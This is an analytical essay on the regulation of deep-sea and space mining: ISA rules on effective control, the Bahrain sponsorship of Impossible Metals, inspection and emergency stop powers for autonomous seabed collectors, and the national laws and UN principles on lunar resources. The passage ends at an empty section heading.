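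By 2025, delegates were at an impasse over how to define effective control. The International Seabed Authority's *Report of the intersessional working group on Effective Control* (2025) records two rival proposals. The United Kingdom and the Netherlands wanted to ask who had the power to direct the contractor, while Canada wanted to require meaningful economic ties. Some delegations worried about shell companies, and others feared that any definition would create new barriers for developing states.

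Chile and Costa Rica also circulated a bracketed clause that goes further than either. It would make another state a company's state of nationality if foreigners control the company, it does no substantial business where it is registered, and its management and financial control are both in that other state.

### The factual approach

The Netherlands and Canada, which had backed different definitions, brought a joint text to the Council in July 2026. Their *Introductory Note to Standard on Effective Control of an applicant or Contractor* (2026) dismisses the regulatory and economic approaches as unhelpful and replaces them with a "factual approach", under which control depends on whose instructions the contractor would in fact have to follow when it works in the Area.

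The Netherlands and Canada's *Standard on Effective Control of an applicant or Contractor* (2026) defines effective control as the ability to ensure that a contractor's "operational conduct, compliance, and procedures" follow the instructions of the state of nationality, another UNCLOS party, or nationals of another UNCLOS party. Only one of them can have effective control at a time.

A state of nationality can gain control without owning shares if a binding contract or domestic law lets it give instructions that override everyone else's. The law must do more than make a sponsored company comply with its contract, and the state must have working agencies that can issue the instructions. A foreign owner gains control if its legal rights in the company let it direct the mining and the state of nationality cannot overrule it.

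The Commission would work through the evidence in a fixed order:

1. Look for a contract or similar instrument that gives the state of nationality overriding power.
2. Look for domestic laws that do the same.
3. Examine the company's ownership, voting rights, financing and founding documents to see who else could direct it.
4. Decide whether the state's power prevails over theirs.
5. Check that the state has agencies able to use that power.

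The Netherlands and Canada insist that starting with the state of nationality creates no presumption in its favour, because the Commission must complete every step.

The approach is less factual than its name suggests. For a company with shares, the Commission could count only four things as a foreign owner's rights: votes, the power to appoint or remove most of the board or senior managers, debt that confers control and, in limited cases, a dominant position inside the company. Informal influence would count only if it amounted in substance to a legal right. Family ties, ordinary commercial dealings and economic dependence would not count by themselves. The Commission would first ask who holds the legal rights, and then whether those rights work in practice.

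Delegates liked the general idea in July, but the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported many reservations, without naming the states involved. One member wanted evidence requirements that would not raise costs for developing countries. Another wanted the standard to address cases where a parent company in one state overrules instructions from the contractor's state of nationality. A regional group wanted the Commission to keep checking control throughout the contract, and to consider the people who influence key operational decisions as well as the shareholders. Another participant asked why the draft relied so heavily on corporate arrangements and how it would reflect a sponsoring state's regulatory authority.

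The sharpest objection on behalf of Pacific states came from an observer, the Maui Nui Makai Network, a group of Hawaiian community organisations. It feared that contractors could manipulate island states that lack the practical means to control activities in the Area. The requirement for working agencies partly addresses this concern. But a small state with a good contract and no inspectors would fail it, and other developing states object to this kind of barrier. Rules that made evidence cheaper to provide would not solve that problem, because the main expense is running a functioning regulator.

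### The Bahrain application

On 8 September 2025 Impossible Metals Bahrain applied to explore for nodules in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. Bahrain is the first Middle Eastern country to sponsor a seabed miner, as Reuters' *Bahrain sponsors deep-sea mining firm Impossible Metals for international permit* (2025) noted. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Application for approval of a plan of work for exploration* (2025), the company is registered in Manama and has its principal place of business there. It applied for six blocks totalling 74,761 square kilometres, all in reserved areas contributed by contractors from Germany, Russia, Japan, France, South Korea and the United Kingdom. It would survey all six for two years, then spend three years on sampling, engineering tests and economic studies in a chosen area.

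The Council has not decided on the application, because the Commission has not sent it a recommendation. The Commission first reviewed the application in early 2026 and sent back questions, which the company answered on 28 May. On 24 June the company reported material changes involving a share transfer agreement, its fundraising and the engagement of an operational partner, and said it would need some months to sort them out. The Commission postponed the case until the first part of the ISA's 32nd session, in 2027. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 14 July 2026* (2026) reported that observers at the Council urged the ISA to reject the application.

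The application's published summary does not identify the shareholders. Impossible Metals itself is Californian, and it announced the application from San Jose. If the Californian company holds most of the votes in the Bahraini one, the first thing the Commission would need under the draft standard is a contract or law that lets Bahrain overrule it. A sponsorship certificate alone would not do, since every sponsor issues one. The outcome would then depend on who has the last word:

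| Who has the last word | Who must sponsor | Are the reserved areas open? |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, through a contract or law and working agencies | Bahrain | Yes |
| Shareholders from another UNCLOS party, such as Canada | Bahrain and that party | No, unless a developing state is in control |
| Shareholders from the United States | Bahrain only, because the United States is not a party | No |

These results are inferences from the treaty and the draft, and the bottom row shows a flaw in both. The draft has no category for owners from a state outside UNCLOS. A Bahraini company would need two sponsors under Canadian control but only one under American control. The reserved areas matter more for this applicant because it has applied only for those. Bahrain could not show that it controls the company unless it had some power to overrule the owners, and the application would fail.

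Chile and Costa Rica's bracketed clause would be even harsher. If the Manama office did no substantial business and the company's management and finances were both in California, the company would count as American. No UNCLOS party could then sponsor it as its own national.

The draft standard would not bind the Commission here, because it covers mining and the application is for exploration. Under the ISA's practice so far, registration in Manama would probably be enough. Even for mining, the draft does not settle how far to look behind a controlling company to its parent or the individuals who own it. According to its closing note, the Council still has to discuss this.

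### Control of the company and control of the machine

The Commission can learn from votes and board seats who can give the company orders. When the collector is autonomous, someone must also be able to change what the machine does to carry out those orders. Several firms in several countries may share that ability.

In 2023 Impossible Metals had a head office in California and a subsidiary in Ontario. When it tests its Eureka III robot in BGR's contract area, Germany will be the responsible state because BGR holds the contract, regardless of who built the robot. Suppose the company later sends a fleet to the Bahraini blocks, with vehicles from Ontario, navigation software from a supplier in a third country and mission planners in California. A Bahraini official who wanted to change how the fleet worked could instruct the company in Manama, which would pass the instruction to its operational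 partner, who would pass it to whoever held the passwords. Bahrain would have direct legal authority over the company in Manama, but perhaps over nobody else in that chain.

The draft standard does not mention machines, software or remote operators. Its definition could cover them, because the software and the mission plan largely determine the "operational conduct" of a vehicle that nobody can watch live. But its list of legal rights supports a narrower reading. A software licence gives the supplier no votes or board seats, and the Commission would probably treat it as an ordinary commercial dealing. The contractor's dependence on the supplier would count only if the supplier had specific rights to direct activities in the Area. A contract that let the supplier approve each dive or disable the fleet remotely might come close to granting such rights. The Commission could ask to see that contract,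 since it may request any information it considers relevant, but it would have trouble fitting it into the list.

A supplier that can update a fleet's software between dives can change which nodules the robots pick up and how close they go to a protected zone, without any change in who holds the shares or votes. There is still a decent argument for leaving suppliers out, since nobody concludes that a foreign manufacturer controls a mine on land because it sold the mine all its excavators. But an excavator's maker does not normally change how the machine digs after delivery.

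Existing rules close part of the gap. The standard clauses of an ISA exploration contract require the contractor's employees, subcontractors, agents and everyone else working for it to observe the applicable law, so a contractor could not easily escape responsibility by blaming its programmers. But the clauses do not guarantee that anyone within the sponsoring state's reach can change how the machine behaves.

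Negotiators have noticed the same problem with ships. The country that registers a ship has jurisdiction over it on the high seas, and that country need not be the sponsor. Lily and colleagues point out that NORI, which Nauru sponsors, has used ships registered in Denmark and Malta. A bracketed clause in the draft regulations would limit contractors to ships and ports of ISA members, unless a non-member accepted the ISA's compliance rules. The clause would not cover a control room on land, which is neither a ship nor a port.

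Chile and Costa Rica's proposed rules on a change of control would require a contractor to give at least 24 hours' notice before control of the company passes to someone else, and would end the contract if the right sponsors were not in place by then. These rules would not apply if the contractor replaced its software supplier or moved its mission planners to another country, because its ownership would stay the same. A separate rule on modifying the plan of work might cover a large change of that kind, depending on how the Council words it.

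The simplest remedy would be to make control of the machines a separate licence condition. An applicant would name everyone who can send commands to its vehicles or alter their software, say where those people work, and show how the sponsoring state could compel them to act. It would report any change before the next dive. The contractor would bear most of the cost of preparing the list, which should matter to sponsors with small administrations. Including the same information under effective control would work less well, because the draft allows only one controller at a time, and a fleet of robots could easily have three.

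## Permission to mine in space

A company that wants to mine the Moon needs permission only from governments, usually its own. Four countries have passed laws that also deal with who owns what the company extracts. A state can grant that ownership only if the ban on national appropriation in Article II of the Outer Space Treaty does not apply to ice and minerals once they are extracted.

### Owning what a machine digs up

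The majority view, according to The Space Review, is that nobody, including a private company, may own a celestial body. Article II bans only "national" appropriation, but this does not help companies, because a private claim to a crater would be worthless unless a state enforced it against everyone else. The dispute is mainly over the minerals and ice in the ground. The Space Review overstates the agreement when it reports a "consensus position" that the ban does not cover these resources because Article II never mentions them. *Space Mining in Practice*, an essay from the European Society of International Law, calls the legality of space mining "highly controversial among states and experts alike".

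The usual argument for ownership compares the Moon with the high seas. No state may claim any part of the high seas, but anyone may fish there, and a trawler's owner owns the catch once it is in the net. The trawler's home state can protect that property in its courts without claiming the water. Article II bars states from claiming sovereignty over the Moon and Article I leaves everyone free to use it, so a miner should own the ice once it is in the hopper. *Legal status of abiotic resources in outer space* (Su, 2022) reaches the same conclusion from the purpose of the ban, which was to prevent conflicts over competing territorial claims. A company that takes ice and leaves has claimed no territory. Su's earlier article, *Legality of Unilateral Exploitation of Space Resources Under International Law*, argued that a state need not wait for an international regime.

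Critics of the comparison with fishing point out that UNCLOS lists fishing among the freedoms of the high seas, whereas Article I of the Outer Space Treaty refers to "exploration and use" and never mentions extraction. Fish also move about and breed, so a modest catch leaves the sea much as it was. Lunar ice is part of the crater that holds it, so a company that strips the deposit has used up a piece of the Moon, and Article II rules out appropriation "by means of use". On this reading, the better comparison is with seabed nodules, which also lie still in a place no state owns and which a miner may own only under the ISA's rules.

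That comparison doesn't settle the matter either. Governments had to write a new treaty to stop miners from helping themselves to the nodules, and the industrialised states that passed their own seabed laws in the 1980s argued that mining had been a freedom of the high seas all along. The Moon Agreement raises the same difficulty, since its ban on property in resources "in place" would be unnecessary if Article II already covered them. (Treaties do repeat one another, so this is weak evidence.)

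The fishing analogy fits small asteroids much better than it fits the Moon. The Space Review quotes a definition of a celestial body as a natural object that cannot be artificially moved from its orbit. Under that definition, an asteroid that a company could bag and tow away would not be a celestial body, and catching it would be much like catching a fish. The conference panel *resource extraction in outer space* discussed a 2023 NASA contract with TransAstra, a Californian company, for an inflatable device to envelop an object in space. The speakers linked it to the right of capture and to the US General Mining Law of 1872.

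### What states have done

When a treaty's wording is unclear, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows an interpreter to consider how the parties have since applied it, if their practice shows they agree on its meaning. Some practice supports ownership of material taken from the Moon. The United States kept the 382 kilograms of rock and soil that Apollo astronauts brought back. The Soviet Union gave a few grains of its own lunar soil to the widow of its chief rocket designer, and a buyer paid $442,500 for them at Sotheby's in 1993. Other governments did not protest. But nearly all of this was small-scale science, and the Orange County Bar Association's *Lunar Space Resource Utilization* (2025) describes sample collection by state-led missions as a limited form of extraction.

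In 2020 NASA tried to supply a commercial example by agreeing to buy lunar soil from four companies, at prices from $1 to $15,000, and to take ownership of it on the Moon. The first three attempts to deliver failed. A lander from the Japanese company ispace crashed in April 2023, a rover from the American firm Lunar Outpost never got off a lander that tipped over in March 2025, and another ispace lander crashed that June.

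National laws are another kind of practice. Israel, in *Space Resources in the Evolutionary Course of Space Lawmaking*, argues that the 2015 US statute matters less for its contents than as a symptom of change in how space law is made and who makes it. Supporters of ownership have difficulty relying on these laws because the Vienna Convention requires agreement among the parties, and other parties have objected repeatedly, including Russia in April 2026. According to the National Space Society's *COPUOS 2025 Report*, several states at that year's session of the UN space committee called the national laws incompatible with Article II, and others defended them. The objectors have not established a ban either, since none of them can point to a practice of treating extracted material as ownerless. The permissive reading is the more persuasive one for material that a miner has already removed,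 and it is weakest where removing the material would consume the whole site.

### Four national laws

The laws came well before the industry. *What on Earth is Happening to Space Law?*, a post on EJIL: Talk! written after the first two laws had passed, estimated that robotic mining on the Moon or asteroids was at least 20 to 25 years away.

| | United States (2015) | Luxembourg (2017) | United Arab Emirates (2019) | Japan (2021) |
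|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who licenses?** | No agency has that job. Others check the launch and the radio. | The ministers for the economy and space | The UAE Space Agency | The prime minister, through the Cabinet Office |
| **What must the applicant show?** | The Act sets no test for mining. | A head office in Luxembourg, sound finances and governance, a risk assessment and cover for the risks | Compliance with conditions that the cabinet sets | A plan giving the purpose, period, place and method, and the ability to carry it out |
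| **What right follows?** | To own, use and sell what the company has "obtained" | Space resources can be owned. | Whatever the permit covers, which can include buying and selling | Ownership on taking possession, if the work follows the plan |
| **Who supervises?** | The federal government, with no agency named | The ministers, continuously | The agency | The Cabinet Office, which can demand reports and inspect |

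The American law sets out the clearest rights and contains the least regulation. It requires the president to promote commercial recovery "subject to authorization and continuing supervision by the Federal Government" but creates no licence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews a payload before launch, and the Federal Communications Commission licenses the radio. Neither agency is responsible for deciding whether somebody should mine a particular crater. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose a procedure for missions that fall outside the existing agencies' responsibilities. The United States was still presenting its proposals in April 2026, at a side event listed in the programme on *Legal Subcommittee* (2026), a page of the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA).

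The Act also doesn't define when a company has "obtained" a resource. Ice in a tank presumably qualifies. A heap of soil that a rover has pushed together and left for later may not. If it did, a company could claim a lot of ground by sending a fleet of cheap rovers to make heaps.

Luxembourg examines the company most closely. Its law requires the applicant to have its central administration in the country, so a nominal office is not enough, and to identify anyone who holds 10% or more of its shares. ISA delegates have failed to agree on these matters for the seabed. An authorisation is personal to the company, which must have its accounts independently audited every year. Ministers must withdraw the authorisation if the company leaves it unused for 36 months, and mining without one can bring a prison sentence of up to five years.

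The UAE law leaves most of the substance to cabinet decisions and permits. The UAE replaced the 2019 text with a decree-law in 2023 and still requires permits for space resources. Japan added its mining rules to an existing licence for controlling spacecraft. Applicants attach a mining plan, and the government publishes its main points unless that would unreasonably harm the business. In November 2022, ispace became the first company to get a licence, for the lander that crashed. Other countries are following. Mak's *Redefining the Rules for a New Generation of National Laws and Agreements* places Italy's space law of June 2025 in a new generation of national rules.

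One mission can need several states' permission. The ispace lander that crashed in June 2025 was Japanese, took off from Florida on an American rocket and carried a small rover from the company's Luxembourg subsidiary. Luxembourg authorised the rover's mission under its 2017 law. If the rover had collected soil for NASA, title to the soil would have come from Luxembourg law, although the rover would have reached the Moon on a spacecraft that Japan supervised. The rover and the lander had the same parent company, which made the arrangement fairly simple. A company could instead choose whichever state required the least, as seabed miners can.

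### The Hague Building Blocks

National laws can't make other states recognise a miner's title or stop two licensed miners from mining the same deposit. The most complete attempt to design rules that would do both came from outside government negotiations. Starting in 2016, the Hague International Space Resources Governance Working Group, which Leiden University helped to run, brought together academics, officials, companies and campaigners. In 2019 it completed its *Building Blocks*, a list of what an international agreement on space resources should contain.

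The scheme covers space mining from the first claim to the settlement of disputes. An operator would register a site internationally and receive a priority right, limited in area and time, to search for and recover resources there. Its home state would have to authorise the mission, which would also need a prior review for safety and harmful effects. Title to the extracted material would come from national law or from agreements between states, and other states would recognise it. States would monitor for harm during the work and consider changing or ending an activity that caused it. The scheme also covers safety zones, liability, visits to sites, and the sharing of benefits without compulsory payments.

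*Space Resources*, a paper from the International Institute of Space Law, explains that the Hague group considered extraction permissible if it respected Article II, and praises this as a fair balance. The priority right is a harder legal problem because it lets a miner keep others off ground from which it has not yet extracted anything. Fishing law offers no precedent for this, since a trawler cannot reserve a stretch of ocean. The ISA grants such exclusive rights on the seabed because a treaty gives it the power. The Hague group wanted states to agree on an international register but had no means of creating one.

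### The Artemis Accords

The year after the Hague group finished, the United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that had 77 signatories by October 2026. In Section 10, on space resources, the signatories affirm that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" and agree that contracts for space resources should be consistent with the Outer Space Treaty. They also commit to telling the UN Secretary-General, the public and scientists about their extraction, and say they will use their experience to help develop international rules.

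Because of the word "inherently", a signatory accepts that some extraction is lawful but can still object that a particular mine amounts to taking over a place. That may explain how a country can sign the Accords and still press the other side's concerns. In 2025, at the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 64th session*, two countries that had signed the Accords did so. The Dominican Republic insisted that states uphold the principle of non-appropriation, and Mexico stressed both that principle and shared benefit. The seventy-seven signatures are good evidence that these governments reject a blanket ban on extraction, but much weaker evidence that they would all accept any given mine.

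### The UN draft principles

Negotiators from both camps meet in a working group of the UN space committee's Legal Subcommittee. According to UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, the group is to study existing law, assess whether more is needed, and draft "initial recommended principles" on which the whole committee can agree. Its five-year plan ends in 2027, when the General Assembly could adopt the principles as a resolution, though they would not be binding.

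The chair, the Australian law professor Steven Freeland, told the April 2026 session that the group would go through the text in order, starting with the preamble, and hold up to six more meetings before the next session. *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) describes the consolidated draft that the group published for the first of these meetings, on 24 September. Earlier drafts gave rival wordings in brackets. Freeland selected, combined or removed these in the September draft, but states can still reopen any part of it.

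In *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, Freeland and Ahmed divided the July 2025 version into provisions on which the group had a broad common understanding and provisions on which it did not. The first part repeats the treaty's ban on national appropriation and adds that nothing in the principles authorises it. The second includes clause 2(E), under which extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation", the same wording as in the Accords. That clause was still in dispute in October 2025, when Space Renaissance International commented on the next version in *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025).

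A bracketed line in the preamble supports the opposite view. It would call space resources, as an object of legal regulation, "an integral part of outer space". Article II covers outer space, so under this wording it would also cover ice.

These sentences matter even though they are not binding. If every member of the committee accepted 2(E), supporters of mining could cite it as the agreement on Article II that state practice has not yet produced, so opponents have reason to keep it out. Other bracketed passages would limit the consequences for whichever side lost by stating that the principles do not affect existing rights and obligations.

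The objections go beyond ownership. One member of the group proposed that states should control all space mining and consider creating a special international body to enforce the rules. The United States has long resisted such arrangements. Opinio Juris' *Space Resource Discussions in the UN Committee* (2021) reports that in 2021 the US saw "neither a need nor a practical basis" for a comprehensive regime. Another member offered a text that would stress predictability for investors and apply only through voluntary national measures. Safety zones and benefit-sharing also remained in dispute.

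In *Space Resource Activities in the UN*, Vylegzhanin and Muntian (2025) expect the principles to attract wide support as a compromise but leave the basic disagreements unresolved. They work at MGIMO, the Russian foreign ministry's university, and their government is the most outspoken critic of the national laws, but the drafts support their prediction. A text that repeats the ban on appropriation and does not address extraction could probably be adopted. The committee works by consensus, so any member can block a text that goes further.

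### Supervising a rover between contacts

The Outer Space Treaty requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of what companies do in space. None of the four national laws mentions machines that act on their own, and neither does the July 2025 draft. The draft repeats the treaty's duty but puts the words "take all necessary measures to" in brackets before "continuously supervise". If those words are kept, a state must make a proper effort to supervise, but without them it must actually supervise all the time. If supervision meant watching a rover, the state would then break its duty whenever the relay satellite set and contact was lost.

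Few governments would read the duty that strictly. An aviation regulator supervises an airline continuously without putting an inspector in every cockpit. It approves the aircraft, training and procedures, reads incident reports, and grounds the airline if something is wrong. A government could supervise a mining rover in a similar way by approving its software and the limits on what it may do, then checking its records after each contact. This is an inference from the treaty's wording and from practice in other industries.

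The limits would have to be in the rover's software, because a boundary that exists only in the licence will not stop the rover. A rover that drives at 0.1 metres a second can travel about 2.9 kilometres during an eight-hour gap in contact. If its licence covers a site one kilometre across, it can leave the site, dig somewhere else and come back before anybody on Earth knows.

Rocket launches offer a good precedent for regulating autonomous mining. Rockets used to carry explosives that a safety officer on the ground could set off if the rocket strayed. The FAA now also allows autonomous flight safety systems, in which onboard software tracks the rocket and ends the flight if the rocket breaks preset rules. The operator has to show in advance, by testing and analysis, that the system is reliable, because nobody can correct it during the flight. A mining regulator could require the same kind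 of proof for the software that keeps a rover inside its site. This is harder in one respect, because a rocket's flight lasts minutes, while a rover has to stay within its limits for months, through software updates that the regulator may never have examined.

Luxembourg comes closest to having the necessary power. Its law requires a company to have control and security arrangements for its technical systems, and ministers could interpret this requirement to cover navigation software. They may also attach conditions to each authorisation. Japan could use the "method" section of its mining plan in the same way. The United States has no mining licence to which it could attach such a condition.

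Others have proposed ways to make the duty more specific. The University of Leicester's *equitable use of space resources* recommends putting due diligence standards into mining licences and calls this essential if states are to supervise companies continuously. Secure World Foundation (2026), an American organisation that works on space sustainability, told a UN meeting on preventing an arms race in space that some information sharing could be seen in light of the supervision duty in Article VI. Both proposals would give a regulator more information between contacts, though neither deals specifically with autonomy.

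Japan's law may give companies the strongest incentive to keep good navigation logs, apparently by accident. A company owns what it extracts in accordance with its approved plan, which specifies where it will mine. If its rover strays over the boundary and mines there, the company may not own what the rover collects. No court has considered this question, but a buyer who knew the law would still want to see a reliable log of the rover's track before paying.

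## Monitoring the machines and ordering them to stop

A limit on how much sediment a mine may stir up is useful only if someone notices when the mine exceeds it and can stop the machines. On the seabed, the company will nearly always notice first. Under its June 2026 draft, the ISA would have inspectors, remote monitoring and several ways to order a stop, but most of these provisions assume a ship with people on board who can answer questions and carry out orders.

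### What an inspector could do

Under the International Seabed Authority's draft, a Chief Inspector would manage a roster of inspectors. Delegations have yet to decide whether the Secretary-General, the Council or a new Compliance Committee would appoint the Chief Inspector. Inspectors could question people who work for the contractor, copy its records, examine its samples and test its equipment.

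In June 2026 Japan and the Netherlands proposed new wording on inspections, under which an inspector could visit a ship or inspect it remotely. A visit to a ship in the middle of the Pacific would depend on the contractor, which would have to say when its next vessel sails, help the inspector get aboard and provide food and accommodation. The Chief Inspector would normally give notice of a visit, but urgent visits could go ahead without it. Remote inspections would need no notice, and the contractor would have to open its computer systems to inspectors, let them question its staff by video and give them access to its monitoring equipment. The contractor would also have to accept real-time surveillance equipment if the Council, the committee or the Chief Inspector required it.

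An inspector who found a danger to people or a risk of harm to the marine environment could issue an instruction that took effect immediately, including one to suspend an activity. In an emergency, the inspector could give the instruction orally and confirm it in writing afterwards. It would last up to seven days, and the Chief Inspector could extend it, probably by seven more.

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported in July that delegates had not settled whether inspectors may interrupt production to examine a machine. They also disagreed about letting inspectors into a contractor's offices, because offices on land fall under a state's jurisdiction. If a company runs its autonomous fleet from a control room in California, an ISA inspector might have no right to enter the room where somebody could stop the machines.

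### Who may order a longer stop

When an inspector's instruction expires, a body with more authority has to take over. The Compliance Committee, which would investigate breaches for the Council, could warn a contractor, demand an improvement plan or issue written instructions. It could also recommend that the Council fine the contractor, or suspend or end its contract. But the Council could not carry out any of those penalties until the contractor had had a reasonable opportunity to exhaust its remedies in court, and a determined company could draw that out for a long time.

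UNCLOS lets the Council issue emergency orders to suspend or adjust a contractor's operations to prevent "serious harm" to the marine environment, and the Legal and Technical Commission can recommend such orders. A mine could exceed a sediment limit without causing serious harm, so this power may not cover every breach that an inspector could act on. The Council also meets rarely. In 2026 it met from 9 to 19 March and not again until 13 July, 116 days later.

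The draft would let the Compliance Committee refer an urgent case to the Commission and issue temporary measures that last until the Council decides. Delegates disagreed about this in July. One insisted that only the Council may issue or suspend emergency orders. Another preferred the Secretary-General, because the Secretariat can respond immediately, and others suggested a rotating sub-group of the Council that could meet between sessions. A regional group would accept temporary measures from the committee if they only contained or reduced the harm and ended once the Council acted or the emergency passed. The regional group's proposal looks like the best option, because the Council keeps the power UNCLOS gave it and someone can still act between its sessions.

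Some delegates also asked what should happen when an emergency involves no breach, such as an accident or a technical fault. This could be common with autonomous vehicles. The committee's powers apply when a contractor is breaking its contract or at risk of doing so, and a company whose approved software fails unexpectedly might argue that neither applies.

If a contractor ignores its instructions, the ISA could take remedial action itself and charge the contractor for it. The draft does not specify which part of the ISA would do this, or how. The ISA has no mining ships or underwater vehicles, so it would have to hire another operator, and that operator could not switch off a robot without the owner's access codes.

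### Machines with nobody aboard

The words "autonomous" and "unmanned" do not appear in the draft's provisions on monitoring, emergencies, inspection and enforcement. "Remote" appears several times, but always refers to the inspector's distance from the mine, never the operator's. "Software" appears once, in a requirement that contractors ensure inspectors can examine their activities "through software". "Personnel" appears throughout. Contractors must train their personnel, make them available for questioning and keep records of their qualifications.

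An autonomous collector would still count as equipment, so most of the rules would apply to it. One rule names mining collectors directly and would require each to carry an electronic system that records the date, time, position and environmental data, in real time where that is technically feasible. But other rules fit badly:

- Every collector would need a satellite tracker, which would be silent on the seabed and report a position only at the surface or on deck.
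- An inspector would give an instruction to a person the contractor has designated or, if that person is absent, to the most senior employee aboard. An uncrewed surface platform of the kind MOBY Robotics plans would have no such employee.
- A bracketed phrase would exempt documents from inspection if a legal duty prevents their disclosure. A confidentiality agreement with a software supplier might then keep the navigation code from the inspector. Several delegations oppose the phrase for a related reason, fearing that it would make inspection depend on the contractor's consent.
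- A contractor that finds human remains or historic objects would have to stop work within 500 metres. If nobody is watching, the finding depends on whether the image classifier recognises a bone.

The gaps are inferences from the wording, and delegates could close most of them by changing a few words. For example, replacing "aboard the ship" with "on duty" would close the second.

### Data that bypass the contractor

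Germany proposed a more far-reaching change in July. Independent experts under the ISA's control would monitor the effects of mining, at least in its early phase, in addition to the contractor's own programme. Monitoring data would go to the ISA immediately where feasible, and without passing through the contractor wherever possible.

Supporters said that contractors should not be the only source of data. Several delegates asked whether the experts would collect measurements or only review the contractor's, and warned against duplication. A few opposed the idea and questioned whether it would add anything. Some also raised technical and operational difficulties with real-time transmission, and one member and one observer asked for a detailed analysis.

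The technical objection is much weaker for tethered collectors than for untethered robots. A tethered collector's ship could forward at least the important readings by satellite, but an untethered robot cannot send most of its data until it surfaces. Germany allows for this by asking for immediate transmission only "where feasible".

The doubt about added value is weaker. The European scientists who monitored GSR's 2021 trial showed that outsiders can take their own measurements alongside the contractor, though monitoring a year-round mine would cost far more than monitoring a test lasting a few days.

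### From the sensor to the stop command

Allseas and The Metals Company plan a capacity of 3 million wet tonnes of nodules a year. A fleet that gathered 12.6 kilograms from each square metre would have to clear about 0.65 square kilometres of seabed a day to reach it. Suppose a mine works at that rate and its sediment plume crosses the permitted threshold at a sensor one kilometre from the collector.

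| Step | Delay | Seabed cleared meanwhile | Source of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plume drifts to the sensor | 5.6 hours | 0.15 km² | Assumed current of 5 centimetres a second |
| The alert travels up to the ship | 3 seconds | 23 m² | Speed of sound in seawater |
| The crew rules out a faulty sensor | 2 hours | 0.05 km² | Assumption |
| The contractor notifies the ISA | Up to 24 hours | 0.65 km² | Draft regulations |
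| The ISA inspects remotely and decides | 12 hours | 0.33 km² | Assumption |
| The order reaches the contractor | 1 hour | 0.03 km² | Assumption |
| The stop command travels down | 3 seconds | 23 m² | Speed of sound in seawater |
| **Total** | **About 45 hours** | **1.2 km²** | |

The two signals through the water take six seconds of the 45 hours. The contractor could cut the total to under eight hours by stopping as soon as its crew had checked the sensor. The draft requires a contractor to suspend work if it can reasonably foresee that continuing would cause an "Incident", but many delegations say the term still needs a proper definition.

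If a crossed threshold does not count as an incident or another event that requires notice, the reading goes into the contractor's routine data. The draft leaves open whether the Commission would review those data monthly or annually. With a 30-day lag, the mine would clear 19.5 square kilometres before anyone outside the company knew. If the reading appeared only in the annual report, due 90 days after the end of the year, a breach on 1 January could stay unknown outside the company for 455 days, while the mine cleared nearly 300 square kilometres.

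Autonomy adds a further problem, because the 24-hour limit starts when the contractor "becomes aware" of an incident. Suppose an untethered robot's software records a breach at noon, the robot surfaces at midnight and an engineer reads the log three days later. The contractor could argue that it became aware only when the engineer did, so reading its logs late would extend its deadline. The ISA could prevent this by starting the 24 hours when the data reach the ship.

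### What an autonomous mine would have to supply

People spend most of the 45 hours finding out what happened and deciding what to do about it. An operator could settle more of this before a dive. The following measures are proposals inferred from the example, though parts of them come from delegations or existing rules. The draft does not require any of them in full.

The machine should keep a log that nobody can quietly alter. A common method is to give each entry a short digital fingerprint, computed from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

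*hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, xₙ)*

Here *xₙ* is the new entry, *hₙ₋₁* is the previous fingerprint, and *H* is a function that turns any data into a fixed-length code. Changing one old entry changes every fingerprint after it. If the robot sends its latest fingerprint to the ISA every few minutes, the company cannot rewrite the log later without the ISA noticing. A typical fingerprint is 256 bits long and takes about an eighth of a second to send over an acoustic link at 2,000 bits a second, so even an untethered robot could do this. Sending fingerprints would partly answer the objection to real-time transmission, since the full data could follow later. The ISA could require them through the data integrity standards that one version of the draft mentions. But a fingerprint does not show that the sensor was accurate, so an independent party would still have to calibrate the instruments.

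Stop conditions should be in the software before the vehicle leaves the ship. The African Group asked in July for thresholds that trigger mandatory responses, including suspension where relevant. For an autonomous vehicle, the list could include a sediment reading over the limit, a failed sensor, a position outside the licensed area and a loss of contact beyond a set time. In the example, a sensor that signalled the collector directly would stop it after 5.6 hours, without anyone having to decide. False alarms would reduce the company's production and give it a reason to argue for loose settings, so the ISA would need to approve the conditions along with the plan of work.

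Finally, the contractor should tell the ISA before changing the software. Under the draft, the contractor would report details of its mining equipment once a year, possibly only if they differed from the plan of work. The ISA could require notice of every update but prior approval only for those that affect the stop conditions, the boundaries or the classifier that selects what to pick up, because requiring approval for every update would delay urgent repairs. The ISA would also need to keep a copy of each version, so that investigators could test the one that was running when something went wrong.

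### A named person in charge

Someone must also have the authority and the means to stop the machine. Shipping regulators have already faced this problem. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a safety code for remotely controlled and autonomous ships, listed as resolution MSC.595(111) in its *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). Under the code, a ship's master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even when not on board, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). The code also covers connectivity, cybersecurity and the remote operations centres from which people control such ships.

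The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory (U.S. Coast Guard, *Adoption of the International Code*, 2026). The IMO plans to adopt a binding version by July 2030 that would enter into force in January 2032. Until then, governments can try out the voluntary version.

The code for autonomous ships would cover only part of a mining operation. It applies to cargo ships, which in international safety rules include most ships that do not carry passengers. A large uncrewed mining ship might therefore qualify, but a robot on the seabed would not. According to the NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which analyses an advanced draft, the code applies to remotely operated and autonomous ships even if they have crew on board, so it regulates how people control the ship.

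The ISA could use the same approach for mining vehicles. Each dive would have a named person on duty who, wherever they worked, could stop the vehicle without asking a manager. The ISA's draft could also bring in the shipping code. One clause would make contractors comply with international rules on safety at sea, but the words "relevant" and "mandatory" are in brackets. If delegates keep "mandatory", the code will not bind miners through that clause until at least 2032.

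### Space without inspectors

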